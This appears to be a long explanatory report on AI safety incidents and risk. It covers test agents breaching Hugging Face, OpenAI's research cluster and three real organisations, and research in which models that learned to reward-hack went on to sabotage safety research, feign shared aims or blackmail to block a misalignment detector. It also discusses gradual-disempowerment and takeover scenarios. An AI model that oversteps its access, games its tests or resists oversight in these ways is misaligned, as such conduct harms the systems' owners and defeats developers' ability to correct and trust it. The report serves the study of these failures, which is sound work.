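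Early accounts overstated the breach in one respect. OpenAI (2026) first said that its models had taken test answers from Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* explains that network restrictions had kept the agents out of the main database, and that they had reached a smaller internal one, with five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such corrections do not mean public reporting has failed, as long as companies date them and make them openly.

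Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its software packages were clean. The finding about the packages is stronger, because confirming that they are intact rules out more than finding no evidence of tampering.

Agents with this much access could have done much more harm, such as deleting customers' data or altering models that other companies download and run. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it only simulated every destructive command it sent to the cloud systems. Most of its 17,600 actions also failed.

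It would be unwise to rely heavily on that restraint. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of those active on a shared message board during the main phase quickly joined in. They also found that activity fell sharply on 12 July, largely because many of the test runs had ended and the break-in was producing little that helped with the scoring. Hugging Face's defences limited the damage, and its staff detected and removed the agents. But the harm also stayed small partly because these agents had nothing to gain from destruction, and a task that rewarded deleting or altering data might have led to more harm.

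The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. They disabled an internal software service on 4 July, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says that none of this affected customer data or its products. These events have had less independent scrutiny because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the later break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did have outside security advisers check its account, and the METR and Redwood investigators took no payment from the company.

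### The breaches that Anthropic found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The earliest case was in April. Anthropic found all three by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

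Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that there were three incidents in the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. That is about one for every 47,000 runs, but this rate can't be used to estimate how often Claude would break into something in ordinary use, because the tests asked models to hack and the breaches depended on mistakes in how people had set up the test environments.

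State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Without Anthropic's search, these incidents might never have entered any database. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the unauthorised access directly to a malfunction of the AI systems.

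The Claude models initially treated their targets as simulated, which makes the worst plausible outcome harder to dismiss, because a model has little reason to be careful with a company's data if it treats the company as fictional. Paganini reports that the three models responded differently from one another to evidence that the targets were real, so nobody could have counted on all of them to stop.

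### Grading the agent incidents

The US military's scale can grade these incidents because it includes financial loss, with thresholds of $100,000 for marginal, $1 million for critical and $10 million for catastrophic. It has no category for stolen data, and the grades are only rough estimates without full cost figures.

| Incident | Actual harm | Plausible worst harm | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
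| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Probably marginal or critical: stolen code and credentials, rebuilt machines, days of emergency work | Catastrophic: mass deletion of data, or tampering with models that many companies use | Yes |
| OpenAI's research systems, July 2026 | Probably marginal or critical: an outage and a compromised cluster | Catastrophic: lasting damage to expensive research systems | Yes |
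| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests, April to July 2026 | At least a security breach, with costs unclear | Depends on what the systems controlled | Probably |

The military's threshold for a catastrophic loss is $10 million, a hundredth of California's, and a large cyberattack could plausibly cause that much damage at a company like Hugging Face. Reaching California's $1 billion threshold would probably require the harm to spread to many of the companies that rely on Hugging Face, and reaching its threshold of 50 deaths would require the harm to affect something like a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI nevertheless called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators used the same term on the blog Planned Obsolescence, though whether small failures predict larger ones is a separate question.

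## Do small failures warn of large ones?

A small failure is a useful warning of a severe one when both have the same cause. If their causes differ, a drop in small failures can make a dangerous system look safe. Safety engineers learned this from factories and refineries. Experiments since 2025 suggest that minor and severe misbehaviour can also share a cause in AI models, although the results depend heavily on how researchers train and test the model.

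### The accident pyramid

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known claim about small accidents. He drew on records from around 1,500 organisations and concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, as the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* recounts. Safety managers usually draw this ratio as a triangle or pyramid. Heinrich also held that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes. If so, a company that prevents cuts and sprains will also prevent deaths, and can use its injury count to judge how close it is to a fatal accident.

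Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are no longer available. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* tested the idea on newer records from seven multinational companies with about a million workers in total. Minor injuries were more common than severe ones, though the ratio varied by company. But only 21% of the reported cases had killed or seriously injured someone, or could realistically have done so if repeated.

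Suppose a company has 100 injuries a year, 21 of which could have been fatal. If it prevents 40 of the other 79 by handing out gloves and teaching people to lift properly, its injury count falls by 40% but the danger of a death stays the same. Similarly, over 15 years in the US, the rate of nonfatal injuries fell by 51% and the rate of deaths by only 25.5%. Some of that difference might come from companies reporting fewer minor injuries, since a sprain is much easier to leave out of the records than a death.

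The researchers also compared the causes of 90 cases. Breakdowns in life-saving procedures, such as the rules for working at height, accounted for 42% of the cases with severe potential and none of the others. This difference partly results from the method, because companies write such procedures for tasks that can kill. The researchers left out explosions and other accidents with several deaths, so their results do not show whether the pyramid works for those.

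The idea has been influential anyway. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former global safety director at General Motors says he and his colleagues noticed in the late 1980s that the dangers killing workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. Senior managers were hard to convince because they believed that nearly eliminating minor injuries would eliminate deaths too.

### The Texas City explosion

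On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through relief valves and out of a vent stack, formed a cloud of vapour and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All the dead were in or near temporary trailers, some of which stood 121 feet (37 metres) from the equipment that released the liquid.

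The refinery's low injury rate made the site look safer than it was. Injury rates mostly reflect personal safety, such as protection from falls and cuts. Process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control, can get worse for years without hurting anyone. The Chemical Safety Board criticised BP for focusing on personal safety rather than process safety. It also blamed OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, for failing to enforce its process safety rules at sites like this one. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) quotes the Board criticising OSHA for focusing its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

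There were better warnings. A 2002 study had warned of a major incident at the site, and the refinery's key risks for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone". The Board's report also describes faulty instruments, budget cuts and earlier incidents in which towers overfilled. An overfilled tower that harms nobody shares a cause with one that explodes, so counting overfilling incidents would have been a better guide to the danger than counting sprains.

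The same test applies to software. The Therac-20's blown fuses were a real warning, because they came from the same programming error that killed patients on the Therac-25. A count of all the machine's faults would not have distinguished them from the harmless ones.

### When ordinary faults combine

Some disasters have no single cause that an earlier failure could have revealed. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) applies it to AI. Perrow held that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a disaster in which several ordinary faults combine. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the operators cannot follow. In a tightly coupled one, a fault in one part quickly affects the others, leaving little time to step in.

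Texas City partly fits this description. The operators had malfunctioning instruments, a poor control display, an inadequate handover between shifts and too little rest. Each of these is common in industry and seldom kills anyone by itself. But people had warned of a major accident there, so the explosion was not incomprehensible in the way Perrow's theory describes.

Perrow also thought that better management could not solve the problem. Giving local staff more freedom loosens the coupling but makes the whole system more complex, while central control does the reverse. An organisation cannot do both, so a large one will remain prone to disasters.

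Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, reply that some organisations do manage both. These organisations leave decisions to the people closest to the problem, while a shared culture and strict priorities keep everyone working towards safety. According to Williams, the psychologist Karl Weick found that they also have backups for important parts, train constantly (often in simulations), and encourage staff to watch for signs of trouble. They treat a small failure as a reason to investigate, even when nobody is hurt.

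Neither side can easily prove its case. A long record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety if disasters are very rare, and a disaster that is "inevitable" once in 10,000 years may not matter for a plant that will run for 40. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams describes, try to reconcile the two theories by looking at how organisations change. A good safety record makes staff complacent, and they gradually replace the written procedures with quicker habits. These work well until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again. High-reliability research explains how organisations resist this drift, and Perrow's theory explains what can happen when they don't. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also treats the theories as complementary, and recommends looking at the people and organisations around an AI system as well as the algorithm.

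### How aviation collects near misses

Aviation has one of the best-known systems for learning from near misses. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report them in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and has no power to punish the people who report. It removes identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out alerts about hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this does not cover crimes or accidents.

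This protection matters because the person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who made the mistake. The system also needs experts who can judge what could have happened. For example, *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* compares a worker who breaks a foot by stepping on a rock in the car park with one whose foot is run over by a forklift. The two injuries look the same in an official log, but only the forklift could easily have killed someone.

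Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often near misses happen. Reports might rise because flying has become more dangerous or because pilots trust the system more. People also have to notice a near miss before they can report it. This is a serious problem for AI, since two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into during tests in 2026 had not noticed the intrusion.

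### Training on insecure code

If a language model writes insecure code because it knows little about security, we have no particular reason to expect it to give dangerous medical advice. But in 2025, Betley and colleagues found that one kind of training could cause a model to do both. They called the effect "emergent misalignment". A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as deceiving its users or encouraging them to break the law.

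Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the replies did not mention them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

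*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code that users had requested for teaching had this effect. This suggests that the effect came from examples in which an assistant secretly gives people bad code, and not from the flaws themselves. The model seems to have learned something more general from those examples.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and also found it when they trained models on other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other topics. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

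Wang and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features, and found 2.1 million of them. One feature was usually active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and that training on bad code strengthens the characters who would write it, so the model picks up the rest of their behaviour.

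Later work supports this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models that anyone can download and found that strengthening a single feature led to misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced such features to web pages about villains and domination. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that similar activity patterns do not show that the same components cause the misbehaviour in every model.

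Measuring the toxic persona feature, the shared cause of the failures, also gave an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature became substantially more active, although the model still showed no misalignment on the test (0%). In these experiments, misbehaviour appeared in the test only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data.

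### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Developers have good reason to keep deliberately insecure code out of a model's training, but they reward models for writing code that passes tests. A model can sometimes earn the reward without solving the problem, for instance by making the program exit before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking. A single case usually does little harm, but reward hacking would matter more if it led to more harmful behavior.

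Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They told models about ways to cheat, either in their instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's own development process. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals, and that some pretended to share their trainers' aims.

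An earlier experiment at OpenAI had a milder result. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight.

Jose and Stastny repeated the Anthropic experiment on a smaller scale with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave the model hints about two ways to cheat. They then put it in invented situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

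Other attempts to produce wider misalignment by teaching models to cheat have been less successful. In one set of experiments with open models, cheating was common but wider misalignment appeared only in some runs. In another, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned many ways to cheat and used them on some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no other misbehaviour. Both models did become misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples, so they were not immune to misalignment. They may have learned a collection of tricks instead of a general willingness to do wrong. If so, their cheating would be a sign of more cheating on similar tasks, but not of sabotage.

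### Fixes that can hide the problem

One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to associate cheating with being a bad assistant. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this the most reliable of the remedies they tried. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat, but the researchers note that an earlier replication by others had found no measurable benefit.

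Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the lesson in advance, using about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four training runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents or inoculation. A developer who relied on the model's stated opinions would have expected it to be less misaligned.

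Adding harmless training data can be just as misleading. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers like Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. Code-related questions could still trigger the misaligned behaviour.

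They found the same weakness in inoculation prompting. Instructions that resembled the original prompt could trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but did not disappear, when the model learned from its own answers or from examples with written reasoning, both of which are closer to how companies train their models. The remedies may still be worthwhile because they reduce misbehaviour overall, but good behaviour on ordinary questions does not show that the cause of the misbehaviour is gone.

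Researchers also disagree about how easily a model recovers. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% with just 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery in another model, which they had trained on risky financial advice. But they noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared. This is a reason to check for accidental differences in the data before trusting a quick fix, though it does not refute Wang and colleagues' result, which came from a different model and different data.

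### From the laboratory to real use

None of these experiments can show how often a deployed AI system would do severe harm. The researchers chose training data or tasks that would encourage bad behaviour, and often gave the model hints. Companies mix far more ordinary data into training and add other safeguards. Recommending a bank robbery in a test is also different from carrying one out, and many of the test situations were fictional.

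Even the measured rates are uncertain. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rates depend on the questions, the AI model that marks the answers and the threshold researchers set for a bad answer. Some tests also fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models and 13 training datasets and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. Such models may therefore pose quite different dangers.

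Laboratory tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Millions of users will try far more kinds of requests than any test contains, and some request may resemble the bad training data.

The same caution applies to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It looks like reward hacking, since the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test would score them. That makes it a reasonable warning about other tasks where an agent could succeed by breaking into something. But similar behaviour can have different causes, and finding out whether the mechanism from these experiments caused the break-in would require examining those models and their training.

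## Can many tolerable failures add up to a severe harm?

Many tolerable failures can add up to a severe harm, and anyone who grades failures one at a time may miss it. Severity scales, risk matrices and the 50-person threshold in American law all concern the harm one failure could do. If a chatbot slightly harms each of 200 million people, every case can look tolerable however large the total is. Some researchers argue that small harms from AI could weaken a society until it collapses or people no longer control it.

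### Chronic and acute risks

Bloomfield and Rushby call everyday AI a "force-multiplier" and warn that minor risks may become intolerable "when replicated on a vast scale". They want developers to study ordinary uses of AI as well as worst cases. Their examples include three harms that require neither a malicious user nor a very advanced model: unemployment caused by systems that are just good enough to replace people, poor work by systems that are worse than they seem, and so much mediocre information that people come to distrust institutions.

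They also borrow the distinction between acute and chronic risks from the study of national infrastructure. An acute risk is of a sudden event, such as an explosion or a blackout. A chronic risk builds up over time, and their examples are weaker social cohesion, declining trust in institutions and long-term changes in how people think. The two can interact. For example, people who have stopped trusting their government may ignore its warnings when a chemical plant catches fire.

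Bloomfield and Rushby would also ask whether a society can recover from each harm. A city can usually restore its power supply after a blackout, but nobody can make a leaked secret confidential again. How quickly a harm happens is a poor guide to its severity, because a sudden harm such as a blackout can be temporary while a slow one can be permanent.

### One accident and 210 million headaches

Bloomfield and Rushby say that it takes a value judgement to compare many small harms, such as distress from using chatbots, with an accident at an AI-controlled chemical plant.

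Suppose an AI system running a chemical plant makes a mistake and 60 people die in one night. Each would otherwise have lived another 40 years, so together they lose about 21 million hours of life.

Suppose that a chatbot keeps its 210 million users at their screens slightly too long, giving each of them one hour-long headache a year. If an hour with a headache is a tenth as bad as losing the hour altogether, the headaches also add up to the equivalent of 21 million lost hours. Each headache would count as negligible on the US military's scale, because nobody misses a day's work.

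Suppose instead that the chatbot sometimes fails to tell people to see a doctor, which gives each user a 1 in 3.5 million chance of dying within the year. About 60 people would die, as many as at the plant, but in different places and on different days. Each user's risk would be below the one in a million a year that Britain's HSE treats as broadly acceptable.

A rule about single incidents would cover the accident at the plant but not the headaches or the scattered deaths. Whether that matters depends on how we compare harms to different people, which philosophers have debated for decades.

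### Adding up the harm

If total harm is all that matters, the accident, the headaches and the scattered deaths are equally bad. Hart calls this view "pure aggregation" and points out that it also applies to "fleeting itches or mildly uncomfortable thoughts". On this view, enough itches would together be more harmful than a death.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross defended this kind of conclusion in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He argued that most people already accept it in practice, because a lower speed limit would save lives but they prefer to arrive sooner. However, the drivers who benefit from the higher limit also share the risk, and nobody knows in advance who will die. His example therefore better supports accepting a small risk to everyone than letting a particular person die to spare others a headache.

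The answer also depends on how bad the minor harm is relative to the severe one, which nobody can measure well. If an hour with a headache is only a hundredth as bad as a lost hour, the headaches do a tenth as much harm as the accident.

### Putting the worst-off person first

T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

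The strict version of this approach compares people in pairs, as Thomas Nagel proposed, and gives priority to whoever would suffer most. On this view, no number of headaches could be as bad as one death at the plant. The scattered deaths are harder to judge. If a regulator considers only the risk each user faced beforehand, nobody has much of a complaint, but if it considers what happened, 60 people have complaints as serious as those of the plant's victims.

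The strict version would also require saving one person from death rather than a million people from paralysis, which few would accept. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* notes that such cases, where the larger group has weaker but still serious claims, strongly challenge opponents of aggregation. Scanlon was open to letting many harms count against a graver one if each was nearly as serious.

### Limiting which harms can add up

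Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed this compromise into a principle called "Aggregate Relevant Claims". It favors saving a large number of people from being permanently bedridden over saving one person from death, but under it no number of very minor harms can outweigh a death.

Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* sets out the steps of limited aggregation. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We then add up the relevant claims on each side and satisfy those with the largest total. The headaches therefore count for nothing against the deaths at the plant. The scattered deaths do count in full if we judge by who actually died.

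This can lead to circular rankings. Suppose that 1,000 lost legs outweigh one death, and a million broken fingers outweigh 1,000 lost legs. If a broken finger is too minor to be relevant to a death, one death still outweighs the million broken fingers. A regulator following the principle could keep switching priorities depending on which two harms it compared. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve the problems caused by such cycles fails. Mann defends the general approach in *The relevance view* but acknowledges that critics, including Tomlin, have called it inconsistent.

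Limited aggregation still seems a sensible basis for safety rules, because it explains why a regulator might ignore passing headaches but add up broken bones. The regulator would have to choose a cut-off and should apply it to the harm people suffer rather than to the size of each incident.

### What "single incident" clauses leave out

California's SB 53 and similar measures count deaths and damage towards their thresholds only if a single incident caused them. The 60 scattered deaths would therefore not be added together, even if the same fault caused all of them. None of the three ways of comparing harm gives a reason to treat a death as less serious because the other victims died on different days.

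One practical reason for such a clause is that a single large accident leaves no chance to step in after the first few deaths. Another is that it is easier to prove that a model caused an explosion than that its advice caused a particular patient's death.

These reasons support limiting the power to suspend a model more than they support limiting what developers must plan for. A developer can stop a harm that accumulates slowly only if somebody adds up the cases, and the developer may be the only one with the records to do it.

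The wording could also cause disputes about financial losses. If a model acting without human oversight stole $100 from each of 20 million people, the total would be $2 billion, twice California's threshold. The developer could argue that these were 20 million separate incidents, but a court might decide that they were a single incident because one faulty model ran one fraud.

### Accumulative existential risk

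Definitions of existential catastrophe can contain a similar restriction. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Toby Ord as saying that he understands a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that are bad in sum. She uses "decisive" risk for the usual picture, in which a superintelligent AI abruptly causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

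In the decisive case, one AI system causes the damage, reaches almost everything and gains power with each step. The accumulative case involves many systems that each damage one part of society, and the damage spreads and combines. Problems that would be manageable alone become dangerous because each makes the others harder to fix.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information resist attempts to restore order. Governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

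The cyberattack would easily exceed California's threshold, but the earlier years of damage that made it so destructive might not. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, as financial regulators do to spot risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she prefers central controls like those on nuclear weapons.

She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since economies largely recovered.

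### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a visible disaster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human writers and artists.
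2. As AI becomes cheaper and more capable, each company or agency has good reasons to give it more of the work and more of the decisions.
3. People then lose influence. They may still vote, but a strike achieves little if the employer does not need the strikers, and a government that taxes AI companies depends less on its citizens.
4. These losses reinforce one another. For example, companies can use their wealth to shape laws, and AI-generated media can change what voters want.
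5. Eventually people cannot reverse the process, even though no AI system has attacked anyone.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explicitly links loss of control to small harms. It argues that humanity can lose control through many local, often rational, decisions to delegate, because no central authority sets its goals. Testing each model separately would not reveal this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the preventive work would have to happen after deployment, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

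Much of the argument depends on its last step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI, or a temporary loss of control, is not permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. To be permanently disempowered, they would have to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

### Would people stop it in time?

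Many people would probably resist long before then. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes the danger worse. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. That would make a permanent loss of control everywhere less likely.

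History supports Jedlička's claim that people resist, but it doesn't show that their resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikers have also usually had power because employers needed their labour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Jedlička does not predict a peaceful correction either, and he thinks the fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

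Institutions may also lose the ability to correct mistakes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments concentrate on visible but minor problems, and that each decision made without people leaves people less able to make the next one. An office that lets AI handle every benefit claim for ten years may have nobody left who knows how to check the AI's decisions.

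Another reply is that AI could help people notice and solve these problems if it does what they intend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that not handing decisions to such systems might be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. But the institutions that build advanced AI also decide whose intentions it follows, and *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that weaker AI systems will already have changed those institutions by the time they build it. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that giving everyone a loyal AI assistant would help only partly, because states and corporations pursue their own goals.

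Power might also end up with a few people rather than with AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*, one commenter asked why shareholders would not keep the profits of companies that AI runs. He wanted a concrete story in which every human loses, and found none in the paper. A co-author replied that he could imagine serious disempowerment even if most of the commenter's assumptions held. The objection weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but rule by a few shareholders would still be a severe harm to everyone else.

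### If everything counts, what comes first?

Almost any AI product could contribute to unemployment or distrust. If each of these contributions counts as a catastrophic risk, the label no longer helps anyone decide what to fix first. People have already made similar complaints about the broadening of the word "safety". Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that accumulative risk is too complex to predict, and answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor critical thresholds and early warning signs. She does not say how to set those thresholds.

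Narrower rules could avoid much of this problem. A law could require developers to add up the deaths and serious injuries linked to the same fault over a year, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects from many patients. That would detect the 60 scattered deaths without treating every headache as part of a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment may injure nobody, so this count would miss it. To detect it, a government could regularly check whether its staff can still overrule an AI system and do the work without it.

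## Can training remove rare severe failures?

Training can make severe failures rarer, but experiments have removed them completely only in simple settings such as video games. Standard training optimizes average performance, which a very rare error hardly affects. Most proposed remedies either give more weight to rare failures or make them occur more often during training.

### How a better average can hide a worse error

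To train a model, developers choose a measure of how wrong each output is, called the loss, and adjust the model to make its average loss as small as possible. Suppose they are comparing two medical chatbots, each of which has answered a million test questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Potentially fatal errors | 0 | 10 |
| Share of answers with an error | 5% | 2.001% |

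If every error counts the same, Model B looks more than twice as good as Model A. It still looks better if a potentially fatal error counts as 1,000 minor ones, because its total is then equivalent to 30,000 minor errors, compared with Model A's 50,000. Model A looks better only if a potentially fatal error counts as more than 3,000 minor ones.

Developers could set the weight that high, but it has no effect on an error that never occurs in training. Model B makes a potentially fatal error once in 100,000 answers. If developers train it further on 20,000 of its answers, there is an 82% chance that none contains such an error, in which case the training has nothing to correct. If the model then answers 10 million questions a day, it will make about 100 of these errors daily. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language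 Models* that rare failures can matter in practice once a model is widely used, and that plain sampling is a very inefficient way to measure them.

Real models with the same error rate can also differ in how bad their errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tested 21 models that anyone can download on 10,000 factual questions and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. Wang fitted each model's more severe errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. In these fits, each extra point of severity makes errors about 13 times rarer for Ministral but only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek.

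This evidence is rough because AI judges scored most of the answers and agreed only moderately with one another, and the ranking of the models changed a lot when Wang used a coarser scale. The scale also measures how misleading an answer is, not how much harm it would do. Wang also used the errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, and the prediction was much too low for 17 of the 21 models.

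### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes low-stakes settings, where good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where it is not. In a low-stakes setting, no handful of decisions matters much, so developers can collect new data and retrain the system before its mistakes do serious harm. If viewers' tastes change, for example, a film recommendation system will make poor suggestions until developers retrain it on what people now watch. In a high-stakes setting, such as running a chemical plant, a single decision can do harm that retraining cannot undo.

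Christiano's formal definition uses three quantities:

- ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the value of the outcome.
- k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an ideal system, to grow no faster than ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions and ρk is roughly the damage the system could do before the next retraining. If T rises from 10,000 to 1 million, the permitted shortfall grows only tenfold, so the average per decision falls to a tenth of what it was. This is reassuring only if ρk is small. For a plant where one decision could kill 60 people, the permitted shortfall could include that disaster.

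Mathematicians can prove that training meets a bound of this kind for some simple models but generally not for neural networks, though Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly. He also warns that a low-stakes setting can still be dangerous, because if people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, thousands of small decisions may gradually make things worse. This is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment.

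The definition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources. An agent that can break into its developer's research systems, as an OpenAI agent did in July 2026, is therefore hard to call low-stakes, even if its task is minor.

### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano set out a formal problem for high-stakes settings called "learning with catastrophes". He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

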